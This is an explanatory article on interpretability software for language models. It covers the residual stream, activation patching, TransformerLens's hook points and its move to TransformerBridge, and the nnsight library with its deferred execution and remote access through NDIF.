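# Building and sustaining shared interpretability software and remote access to model internals

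## What it means to reach inside a model, and who provides the tools

Interpretability research studies how a trained model arrives at its output. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Given some text, the model uses its parameters to compute a long series of other numbers, the last of which determine the next word. To find out why the model produced that word, researchers have to record the intermediate numbers, and usually also change some of them to see which ones affected the result.

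Doing this takes special software and, for the larger models, hardware that many university groups do not own. Several open projects supply the software, and at least one, the publicly funded National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), also lends out the hardware. These projects work with open-weight models, such as those in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

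### The forward pass

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use, each list has 768 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. One run through the model is called a forward pass. It yields one new token, which the software appends to the text before starting the next pass.

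Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: at the word "it", for example, an attention head (one of several units working in parallel) might put most of its weight on an earlier noun and bring over information from that noun's list. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and often does the job of recalling facts. Neither part overwrites the list it receives. Each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

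$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the lists that enter the layer and $h'_\ell$ for the same lists once the attention output has gone in. Apply the formula layer after layer and the whole computation becomes one long sum: the input lists, plus whatever each attention part and each MLP has added so far. This running total is the residual stream. (The formula leaves out normalisation steps, which rescale the stream before each part uses it. For a fixed input they come close to a single scaling factor, so the sum remains a good guide.) Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask what one attention head in layer nine contributed and study that piece alone.

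An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes during the pass. Examples include the residual stream after layer nine at the fifth token and the output of a single head. Unlike parameters, activations change from prompt to prompt, and ordinary software discards most of them once later layers have used them. To keep one, a researcher attaches a hook, which is a function that the software calls when the computation reaches a certain place. A hook point is a named place that accepts such functions. The function can copy the activation, or it can perform an intervention, which means returning a different activation for the rest of the model to use.

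According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot observe or alter the computation in between. Asking the chatbot to explain itself produces more text, not activations. Even with open weights, someone still has to run the model with software that exposes its internals. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced both systems, noted that the standard programs for serving open models to many users, such as vLLM, also gave only black-box access at the time.

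### One experiment, step by step

The most common intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with two landmarks; the goal is to find where in the model the landmark's identity has its effect.

The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it should complete with "Paris", and saves the activations from this clean run. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in", for which the model should favour "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but a hook replaces the activation at a single chosen place, such as the MLP output in layer six at the last token of the landmark's name, with the saved one from the clean run. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. If the model now leans towards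 "Paris", the copied activation carried information about the landmark that the later layers used.

To measure the lean, researchers often subtract the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris" in each run, and then compute

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose, for example, that the difference $D$ is $+4$ in the clean run, $-4$ in the corrupted run and $+2$ in the patched run. The effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every location of interest. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one once takes 144 patched runs for a single pair of prompts. This requires very little computing for GPT-2 small but a substantial amount for a model a thousand times larger.

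*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used causal interventions of this kind to trace one behaviour of GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. The behaviour was completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. Researchers still use the technique. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, scores its patches with the same kind of formula.

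A patching result is easy to over-interpret, though, because it reflects only the difference between the two prompts. Parts of the model that represent "the answer should be a city" do the same thing in both runs, so the landmark experiment cannot detect them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of patching also affects what a result shows. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which ones are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which ones are necessary for it. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting just one changes little, and a researcher who ran only that test might conclude that neither matters.

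Even the method of corrupting the prompt can change the result. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark's name with adding random noise to the numbers that represent it in the input. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, adding noise gave a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping the name did. Both methods return plausible-looking numbers without an error message, and so would a library that patched the wrong position or a slightly rescaled activation. This is one reason interpretability software has to be exact about what it copies and where.

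### A library, a service and a website

Newcomers tend to confuse three kinds of product. A library is code that researchers install on their own machines, and they supply the model and the graphics processors (GPUs) themselves. A hosting service keeps the model running on someone else's GPUs, and researchers send it experiments over the network. A browsing website shows precomputed results, and visitors don't need to write code.

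TransformerLens is a library that gives many model families a common set of hook points. Neel Nanda created it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain it. With nnsight, a library led from Northeastern University, researchers instead write ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks, and run it inside the model, either on their own machine or remotely. NDIF, the companion service to nnsight, keeps large open-weight models loaded on GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois and runs the nnsight experiments that people send it. Neuronpedia, founded by former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, is a website for browsing more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data.

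The most important distinction is between nnsight and NDIF, because one setting in a researcher's code determines whether it runs locally or on the NDIF service. Anyone anywhere can use nnsight on their own hardware, but NDIF's publicly funded GPUs are for research and educational users with a US affiliation or collaborator.

The categories also overlap. Neuronpedia lets visitors change a model's activations and see the effect, which requires running live models behind its web pages. It has run several of these models, including Llama 3.3 70B, through nnsight, so a fault in nnsight could affect Neuronpedia visitors who have never heard of the library.

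### How large are the models that researchers study?

The case for a hosted service rests largely on the claim that researchers study small models because they cannot run big ones. The best-known evidence comes from the builders of NDIF, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of transformer interpretability. They removed surveys, tutorials, papers without experiments, papers that used only closed, custom or non-transformer models, and anything from before 2019, which left 184 papers. For each, they found the largest open-weight model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, where guessing earns about 25%. They estimated missing scores for older models from models of similar size. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much stronger open-weight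 models had become available.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also found that in 2019 and 2020 the median open-weight language model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and that in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. They describe this as a growing disparity, but the ratio fluctuated widely in the years between, with values including 67.7 and 4.8.

These figures are out of date. The papers are from 2024 or earlier, and many models with only a few billion parameters now score above 40% on MMLU. The same count today would probably show a smaller share of weak models, even if nobody had gained access to more GPUs.

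The survey also doesn't establish why researchers chose small models. Its authors suggest that engineering and infrastructure barriers are part of the reason, and loading a model with 530 billion parameters does take about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines. But they were also presenting a service designed to remove those barriers, and small models have other advantages. Nanda writes in the TransformerLens documentation that one of the pleasures of the field is that many important problems need only a small model and an online notebook.

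There seems to be no later count by the same method. The limited newer evidence suggests that small models remain common. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that much of the research still relies on simplified tasks and small models, whose lessons may not transfer to realistic settings. For science as a whole, *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the average AI model built in 2024 was 6.9 times as large as the average model that scientists adopted. That figure covers every field and includes many image models, so it is weak evidence about interpretability in particular.

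Limited infrastructure does not explain the use of small models in one recent study. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran its experiments on nodes of H100s, powerful data-centre GPUs, but its language models were GPT-2 small and a four-layer transformer. The study tests whether automated methods recover the right mechanism, so it needs models for which earlier researchers have worked out a reference answer, and those are mostly small. More hardware would not have changed the choice. Large models also take more of a researcher's time to study, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the relevant computation may be spread over many components.

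More material on large models has become available. Neuronpedia's catalogue still includes GPT-2 small, but it also has nine entries in the range of 20 to 32 billion parameters and extends to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The catalogue shows what is available, not what people use. Overall, the evidence suggests that some researchers want large models but cannot run them, while others would stay with small ones even if GPUs were free. The 60.6% figure is therefore not a sound measure of unmet demand for a hosted service.

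### Build costs and standing costs

Each of these tools has a build cost, the cost of writing the first working version, which a team can estimate and pay once. It also has a standing cost, which recurs for as long as anyone offers the tool and comes mainly from maintenance, computing and user support.

Maintenance is the least visible of these, because a library can break or go out of date even if nobody changes its code. New model families may each arrange their internals differently, and TransformerLens now covers more than 50 families. It has also replaced its main interface, so its maintainers keep the old one available and publish a guide for moving to the new one. They also answer bug reports and run a Slack community. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) announced the software that now runs Neuronpedia's models and took on similar obligations. His team had checked its outputs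 on more than 50 models, would repeat the checks periodically, and expected to keep adding new models as they came out.

Computing costs fall most heavily on services, which have to keep models loaded even when nobody is running an experiment, whereas a library's users pay for their own GPUs. The National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to establish NDIF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Such an award can pay to build a service and run it for some years, but the service still needs GPUs after the money runs out.

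The products therefore fail in different ways when a team leaves. An abandoned library still works for the models it already supports, if users keep the old versions of the software it depends on, but it gradually loses value as the field moves to newer models. A website can keep its stored pages online fairly cheaply after its live features have gone. A hosted service stops as soon as nobody pays for the machines. An engineering team with a fixed budget and an end date can finish a library release, but a service will need funding after the team's project ends, so the team needs to know who will provide it before starting.

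## Building a library with fixed hook points: TransformerLens

Suppose a researcher wants to run the landmark experiment on GPT-2 and then on Llama. Most people load such models through Hugging Face Transformers, an open library of model code, where internal names differ between model families. GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h`, and Llama's are under `model.layers`. The steps of the computation can differ too. An attention head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from the tokens so far to determine how much of each token's "value" to copy. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values in one operation, while Llama uses three. A hook written for one model therefore fails on the other.

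TransformerLens avoids this by giving every supported model the same hook points under the same names. According to the TransformerLens README, Nanda wrote the library because he was frustrated that open-source software helped people use or train models but offered very little for examining their internals. He took much of the interface from Garcon, an internal tool at Anthropic.

### One transformer for every family

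In versions 1 and 2, users loaded models through a class called HookedTransformer. It was a single general transformer, written from scratch, with settings for the ways model families differ. To load Llama, for example, the library first read the model's configuration from Hugging Face and translated it into its own settings, such as the number of layers and the type of normalisation. It then built a transformer with those settings and rearranged Llama's trained weights to fit, for instance by cutting the query matrix into one piece per attention head. By default it also simplified the weights, in ways explained below. Once the model was loaded, TransformerLens computed all its activations and outputs with its own code instead of Hugging Face's code for Llama.

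Because the library's developers controlled that code, they could put a hook point wherever they liked. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a hook point as an identity module, a component that returns its input unchanged. PyTorch lets outside code attach functions to any module, so an identity module makes a place in the computation reachable without affecting the result. Each one has a fixed name. `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` holds the queries in block 5, for example, and `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` holds the residual stream after that block. (Blocks are layers, counted from zero.)

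With these names, the landmark experiment takes a few lines:

```python
place = "blocks.6.hook_mlp_out"

_, clean = model.run_with_cache("The Eiffel Tower is in")

def paste(act, hook):
    act[:, colosseum_pos] = clean[place][:, eiffel_pos]
    return act

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The Colosseum is in", fwd_hooks=[(place, paste)]
)
```

`run_with_cache` runs the clean prompt and stores the activation at every hook point. During the second run, `paste` receives the MLP output of block 6 and overwrites the values at the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved values from the last token of "Eiffel Tower". The researcher has to look up both positions because the names may split into different numbers of tokens. To repeat the experiment on Llama, the researcher loads a different model, checks the positions again and keeps the rest of the code unchanged.

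`run_with_hooks` removes the hook function when the run ends. Researchers can also attach hooks by hand, for example to keep them in place during training, but those stay until someone removes them. If a hook is forgotten, every later experiment in the notebook runs on an altered model and gives wrong results without any error message.

### What loading did to the weights

HookedTransformer's default processing made models easier to analyse without changing their predictions. Most of it relies on how layer normalisation works. Let $x$ be one token's list of $n$ numbers in the residual stream. Before a GPT-2 layer uses $x$, it subtracts the mean $\bar x$ and divides by the standard deviation:

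$$\hat x = \frac{x - \bar x\,\mathbf 1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}}$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. (In practice the formula also has a tiny constant, epsilon, to prevent division by zero.) The model then multiplies each entry by a trained scale $\gamma$ and adds a trained shift $\beta$. The result goes into a linear step with weights $W$ and bias $b$. Since scaling and shifting are also linear, the library can merge them into that step:

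$$W(\gamma \odot \hat x + \beta) + b = (W\,\mathrm{diag}\,\gamma)\,\hat x + (W\beta + b)$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This is called folding. Take a toy case with two numbers per token and one output: $\hat x = (1, -1)$, $\gamma = (3, 0.5)$, $\beta = (1, 4)$, $W = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$. The original route scales and shifts $\hat x$ to $(4, 3.5)$, and the linear step gives $8 - 3.5 + 0.5 = 5$. After folding, the weights are $(6, -0.5)$ and the bias is $-1.5$, which gives $6 + 0.5 - 1.5 = 5$ again. The researcher now has one set of weights to interpret where there used to be two.

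Centring uses the fact that normalisation throws away the mean. The stream is a sum of contributions, $x = \sum_k c_k$, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so

$$x - \bar x\,\mathbf 1 = \sum_k (c_k - \bar c_k\,\mathbf 1)$$

and the library can subtract the mean from each contribution in advance, by adjusting the weights that write it. Every later layer receives the same $\hat x$ as before. It is less clear what this achieves. The writer of TransformerLens' *Further comments*, which derives these steps, professes to have no idea why removing this one dimension would be useful. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* offers a reason, which is that the size of the residual stream becomes easier to interpret.

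Two further steps deal with the logits and with attention. A model's probabilities don't change if every logit goes up or down by the same amount, so the library centres the final weight matrix to remove any such common shift. In attention, each head averages the values with weights that add up to 1. A constant bias on the values therefore comes through the average untouched, and the library moves it into the output bias of the whole layer:

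$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_{\text{heads } i} W_O^{(i)}\, b_V^{(i)}$$

All four steps preserve the model's next-token probabilities, apart from rounding, but they alter some of the numbers that researchers read along the way.

| Processing step | What differs from the original model | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folding layer normalisation | The normalised activations, which lack $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | The output of the linear step that follows |
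| Centring the writing weights | The residual stream and each contribution to it, which lose their means | Everything computed after a normalisation |
| Centring the final matrix | All logits, by a common amount for each prediction | Probabilities and differences between logits |
| Folding value biases | Each head's values and individual output | The total output of the attention layer |

The "Paris" minus "Rome" score from the landmark experiment is the same with or without processing, because it is a difference between logits. Other measurements do depend on processing. In direct logit attribution, a researcher multiplies each component's contribution to the stream by the final matrix's weights for "Paris", to see how much that component contributed to the word's logit. If the last $\gamma$ has not been folded into those weights, the calculation omits it and the attributions are wrong.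 A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can also give different scores if a researcher trains it on the original model's residual stream and then applies it to a centred one.

The steps aren't valid for every model family either. Llama and many other recent models use RMS normalisation, which divides by the root mean square and doesn't subtract the mean. According to TransformerLens' reference page, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, the library can still fold the scale for these models, but it has to leave out the biases and the centring. Subtracting a mean that the model uses would change its output.

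### Why each new family became expensive

Under this design, supporting a new model family meant rewriting its forward pass inside TransformerLens, writing rules to convert its weights, and showing that the copy behaved like the original. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of the current major version, Larson (2026) calls this the biggest pain point of earlier versions. Support for new models lagged behind the field, requests for specific models piled up, and any difference from the Hugging Face version was a possible bug.

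Some of those bugs reached users. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists accuracy improvements in version 2.9.0 that brought several models closer to their behaviour in Transformers, and a fix for odd outputs from Bloom models when they reused stored results from earlier tokens. A later set of TransformerLens' *Releases* lists a correction in version 2.15.1 to how Llama models encode token positions. Anyone who studied the affected models with earlier versions may have analysed a slightly different computation from the one the models' developers trained.

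One researcher fine-tuned GPT-2 to work without layer normalisation and published the result in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*. A commenter shared code for loading this model into TransformerLens. The code has to disable the normalisation again by hand, because the library overwrites the model's epsilon with its own. A general transformer implementation has to make assumptions about the models people load into it, and this model broke one that had been safe for ordinary GPT-2.

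Meyer had already reported in *TransformerLens 2.0*, the announcement of the previous major version, that contributors were unsure how to add a model and had trouble making its logits match Hugging Face's. He listed three possible remedies: a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plug-ins that outsiders could publish, and a more modular configuration system. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the solution. Version 3 is built around the wrapper and also supports plug-ins.

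### Wrapping the original model

TransformerBridge, released with version 3.0 on 17 April 2026, leaves the Hugging Face model in place and wraps it. For each architecture it needs an architecture adapter, a piece of code that tells the library where that architecture keeps its parts. When a user loads a model, the library fetches the model from Hugging Face, picks the matching adapter, translates the configuration and registers the hook points. The adapter's main job is to map names, as in these examples:

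| Part of the model | Name in TransformerBridge | Llama in Hugging Face | GPT-2 in Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
| Layers | `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
| Query step within a layer | `attn.q` | `self_attn.q_proj` | part of `attn.c_attn` |
| Final scores | `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* describes two other parts of an adapter. One records properties of the architecture, such as its type of normalisation. The other gives rules for reshaping weights into the library's layout, including how to split GPT-2's combined query, key and value matrix.

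The TransformerLens guide describes writing an adapter as mostly bookkeeping, which is probably true for a close relative of Llama. A contributor copies the nearest existing adapter, changes the names, registers the new class in three files, writes tests and compares up to five small models with their Hugging Face originals. The guide's list of pitfalls suggests what takes time. For example, model families that look identical can store epsilon under different names, and an adapter that omits one setting about attention heads will reshape the weights wrongly. According to the guide, the biggest waste of time is starting to code before understanding the architecture. With adapters, contributors no longer have to rewrite each new model, but they still have to read and understand it.

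At launch the bridge supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, Larson reported, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. One adapter serves every size and fine-tuned variant that shares an architecture. Outsiders can also publish adapters as separate packages, using the mechanism in TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration*, so a lab with an unusual model doesn't have to wait for the core team.

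Larson says the redesign took more than a year to plan and implement, with help from many contributors. An early funding appeal, Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding*, said that a proof of concept already existed and promised that users would be able to add any PyTorch model by configuring one file.

### Moving from version 2 to version 3

In most notebooks, the user replaces the import and the loading call, and `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work as before. But the bridge loads Hugging Face's weights as they are, without the processing described above. To restore that processing, the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading.

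An old notebook for direct logit attribution that is migrated to the new loading call without the compatibility call may therefore run without an error or warning and return different attributions. The compatibility call also changes the weights in place, so undoing it requires reloading the model. TransformerLens recommends it for attribution and for code that relies on the old hook names, but advises against it when the goal is to match Hugging Face's logits.

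The hook names have also changed to use `hook_in` and `hook_out` everywhere, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` becomes `blocks.0.hook_in`. Old names survive as aliases, but the documentation is inconsistent about them. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, they work on any bridge, but according to the compatibility page, they are registered only after the compatibility call. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* also maps two old names to `attn.hook_out`, even though one stood for the attention output and the other for the residual stream after that output is added. Anyone porting an experiment should compare the numbers from the old and new versions and not rely on the names alone.

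Version 3.0 also dropped four loading options. Two controlled how a model was placed on devices, including splitting it across several GPUs. The others let users load only the first few layers or set the maximum input length. By June 2026, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the loading call again let users set the number of devices and the maximum input length, although the migration guide still listed both options as removed.

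The number of models TransformerLens supports has grown quickly since its launch. Its repository listed more than 140 architecture families and 15,000 models in early September 2026. Many of the additions came from AI-written adapters. The project had not yet run its checks on some of the largest models at full size.

HookedTransformer was still available at that point, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. Larson's announcement was more cautious, describing removal as an intention that the project had yet to make official. It also named the aliases for old hook names as a candidate for removal in version 4, because they take effort to maintain. Old experiments should keep running on version 3, but a team that builds on HookedTransformer today will have to migrate later.

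### Uniformity against fidelity

The bridge mostly does what Larson says, applying the familiar tools to the real Hugging Face model, but attention is a partial exception. Researchers often want numbers from the middle of the attention calculation, such as how much weight a head gives to each earlier token, and a wrapper around the whole component exposes only its input and output. Some bridge components therefore still reimplement attention to put hook points inside it, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* shows for one type.

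Doing this brings back the old risk. When the project added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the bridge's version of attention assumed Llama's way of encoding positions, and its logits differed from Hugging Face's by up to 13.6, easily enough to change the predicted word. The developers found and fixed this while writing the adapter. For Google's VaultGemma, compatibility mode shifted the logits by 9.6 even with every weight-processing step switched off, and they left finding the cause for later work. For other families, including Llama 4, the adapter leaves attention entirely to Hugging Face's code. This keeps the computation faithful, but researchers may lose access to some of its intermediate steps.

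Common names are also less reliable across models with different architectures. In compatibility mode, the old names for the inputs to attention and the MLP normally return the residual stream before normalisation. In OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, which place normalisation elsewhere in the block, they return the stream after attention. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 compress keys and values together, so they don't have the separate old names for the query, key and value inputs. HyenaDNA, a model of DNA sequences, has no attention. The same code will run on many of these models, but the researcher still has to check that a result from one means the same thing in another.

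Whether a team building such a library should reimplement models depends mainly on how many model families it needs to support and for how long. Reimplementation is reasonable for a short, fixed list of models, such as the small ones people use for teaching and repeating earlier results. The team can expose every intermediate step, and its code doesn't change when Hugging Face's does. But each addition takes a lot of work, and users have to trust that the copy is accurate.

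Wrapping makes more sense for a library that aims to keep up with new releases. It takes less work per family and starts from the real model, but it makes the library depend on the internal names in someone else's software. The TransformerLens developers have already had to adjust their Mamba adapters after an update to Transformers. A team with an end date could finish the core of a wrapper and adapters for the families that exist when it starts. After that, someone would still have to write an adapter for each new architecture and decide how much of its attention to reimplement.

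## Building a library that runs the researcher's own code inside the model: nnsight

TransformerLens offers hook points only where its developers put them, and only for architectures that have an adapter. nnsight wraps whatever PyTorch model the researcher already has, without needing predefined hook points or an adapter, and runs the researcher's ordinary Python code at the right moments during the forward pass.

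PyTorch arranges every model as a tree of modules, from the whole model down through its layers to single linear steps. When nnsight wraps a model, it builds a matching tree of objects, each of which gives access to one module's input and output. This also works for networks that aren't transformers. NDIF's *nnsight*, the package page for the current version (0.8.4, from 23 November 2026), demonstrates it on a network of two linear layers by setting the first layer's output to zero. The second layer multiplies those zeros by its weights and adds its bias, so the final output should equal the bias. Users can run this test in a few seconds to check that an intervention took effect.

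Because nnsight keeps each model's original module names, researchers have to adapt code written for GPT-2 to use it on Llama. Those who want the same names across models can add nnterp, a smaller library built on nnsight.

### Changing "truth" to "lie"

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues introduce the interface with an experiment on three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. A neuron here is one entry in the long list of numbers that an MLP computes internally, and this model has 14,336 of them per layer. The MLP's last step, `down_proj`, converts that list into the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. In the style of the current version, the experiment looks like this:

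```python
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", dispatch=True)
step = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    step.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    logits = model.output.logits.save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax()))
```

The indented lines are the tracing block. The first sets the values of the three neurons at the last token to 10 in the input of layer 16's `down_proj`. The second saves the logits for use after the block. With the intervention, the model produces "lie" instead of "truth".

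Let $a_i$ be the value of neuron $i$ before the intervention and $w_i$ the list of weights that `down_proj` multiplies by it. The MLP's output is the sum of all the $a_i w_i$, so the intervention shifts the residual stream at the last token by

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in \{394,\,5490,\,8929\}} (10 - a_i)\, w_i$$

and layers 17 to 31 then compute with the shifted stream. The example is there to show the code. One prompt is not evidence that these neurons reverse the meaning of statements in general.

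With plain PyTorch hooks, the researcher has to write a function that edits the input, attach it to the module, tokenise the prompt, run the model and remove the hook. This takes six lines of code, compared with three in nnsight. nnsight also removes its own hooks after the run, which guards against leaving one in place by accident, a mistake that is possible in TransformerLens. To make a lasting change, the researcher uses a separate `edit` function.

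Python normally runs each line immediately, but when it reaches the line with the 10, the model hasn't processed the prompt yet, so there is no activation to change. nnsight solves this problem with deferred execution. It holds back the contents of the block, starts the forward pass, and carries out each instruction when the model reaches the relevant module. The library has done this in two quite different ways.

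### The original design: an intervention graph

In the original design, `step.input` returned a proxy, which stood in for the future activation. Each operation the researcher performed on a proxy, such as indexing it or adding a number, added an entry to a record called the intervention graph and returned another proxy. To record these operations, the developers overrode Python's basic operations and wrapped 217 PyTorch operations on tensors, which are PyTorch's arrays of numbers.

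The formal definition begins with the model's own computation graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues adapt it from Theano, an earlier deep-learning library:

$$C = (V, A, E), \qquad E \subseteq (V \times A) \cup (A \times V)$$

$V$ is the set of variable nodes, which stand for values, and $A$ is the set of apply nodes, which stand for operations. In nnsight, the model's apply nodes are PyTorch modules. $E$ is the set of arrows, each running from a value to an operation that uses it or from an operation to the value it produces. A value can feed several operations, but each operation produces only one value. The arrows never form a cycle.

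An edit by the researcher is a small graph of the same kind, $C' = (V', A', E')$, with two sets of arrows that connect it to the model:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The arrows in $\mathcal{G}$, called getters, carry a value from the model into one of the edit's operations. The arrows in $\mathcal{S}$, called setters, carry a result of the edit back into one of the model's operations. In the neuron experiment, a getter takes the list that enters `down_proj` to an operation that overwrites three of its entries, and a setter passes the new list to `down_proj`. Saving the logits is a second edit, with a getter and no setter. The intervention graph is the union of all the edits.

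One further rule keeps the combined graph free of cycles. For every getter $(v_i, a'_j)$ and setter $(v'_k, a_l)$, there must be no path from $a_l$ to $v_i$, and none from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$. Suppose a researcher tried to read the output of layer 20 and write it into layer 16 during the same pass. Layer 20 depends on layer 16, so the arrows would close into a loop:

$$v_i \to a'_j \to \dots \to v'_k \to a_l \to \dots \to v_i$$

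The computer would need each value before it could compute the other. The researcher can still do this in two passes, by saving the value in the first and using it in the second. The rule only makes sense for the getters and setters of a single edit. If it applied across all edits, it would forbid the neuron experiment, which writes in layer 16 and then reads the logits.

A graph like this is easy to save and send because nothing in it has run yet. It lists operations, their arguments and the modules they attach to. It contains no model weights, and no activations except any that the researcher supplies as data. nnsight could save it as JSON, a plain-text format. A machine can build the graph from an outline of the model that gives the shapes of its parts but not the trained parameters. Only the machine that runs the graph needs those parameters, and it doesn't need the researcher's notebook,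 so `remote=True` could send the same experiment to NDIF.

While the model ran, nnsight used the graph to delete each intermediate value as soon as no remaining operation needed it, since a single activation can take up a lot of GPU memory. Calling `.save()` on a value added an operation to the graph that did nothing except keep that value from being deleted.

### How it compared with other libraries

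Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed this version of nnsight against TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit. With pyvene, researchers describe an intervention as a configuration and the library attaches the hooks for them. It can also run on top of nnsight. David Bau, the last author of the nnsight paper, wrote baukit, a set of utilities for recording and editing activations on a local machine. The test used one machine with four H100 GPUs and a batch of 32 prompts of the "John and Mary" kind. Times are in seconds.

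| Library | Load GPT-2 XL | Load Gemma-7B | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Gemma-7B | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took roughly three times as long to load a model, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. The paper describes the patching times as comparable, which is right for the two larger models, where TransformerLens was slightly faster than the others. But on GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others.

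An extra 15 seconds of loading time is a small part of a long experiment. For example, patching each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads once takes nearly six minutes, at about a third of a second per run. The delay matters more to someone who restarts a notebook many times a day. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that researchers with their own GPUs should choose a library mainly for its features, ease of use and fit with their existing code.

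That advice still seems sound, but the numbers are out of date. TransformerLens has since replaced the loading code that made it slow, and nnsight no longer records interventions as a graph.

### The new design: a thread that waits

From version 0.5, nnsight runs the researcher's code itself. The mechanism uses a thread, which is a sequence of instructions that a program can run alongside its main one. NDIF's *nnsight* page for version 0.6.2 describes how it works, and for the neuron experiment the steps are as follows:

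1. nnsight reads the source code of the tracing block and skips over the block without running it.
2. It starts a worker thread to run that code. The first line asks for the input of `down_proj` in layer 16, which doesn't exist yet, so the worker waits.
3. The model runs in the main thread until it reaches `down_proj`. A PyTorch hook there gives the real tensor to the worker, and the model waits.
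4. The worker sets the three entries to 10. The next line asks for the model's output, so the worker waits again, and the model carries on with the edited list.
5. When the model finishes, the worker receives the output and marks the logits to be saved.

The two threads take turns, so they can't both change the same activation at once. The page for version 0.8.4 describes the same behaviour for users, with real tensors inside the block, but it doesn't discuss threads, and some details may have changed since 0.6.2.

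The new design helps most with control flow. Suppose a researcher wants to edit layer 20 only if some activation in layer 10 is above 50. In the old design, the activation didn't exist yet when nnsight was building its graph, so Python couldn't decide which branch of an `if` statement to take. Loops had a similar problem. An example in the 2024 paper that trains a small add-on to Llama has to use nnsight's own iteration and logging commands instead of Python's. In the new design, the worker has the actual value, so ordinary `if` statements, `for` loops and `print` calls work.

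Researchers can also now debug by looking at values directly. In the old version, printing a proxy showed a description of an entry in the graph, which was little help in working out why an activation was all zeros. The old version could also do a trial run with fake tensors, which have a shape and a data type but no numbers, to catch errors such as an index that was too large before the real run began. This trial run is still available.

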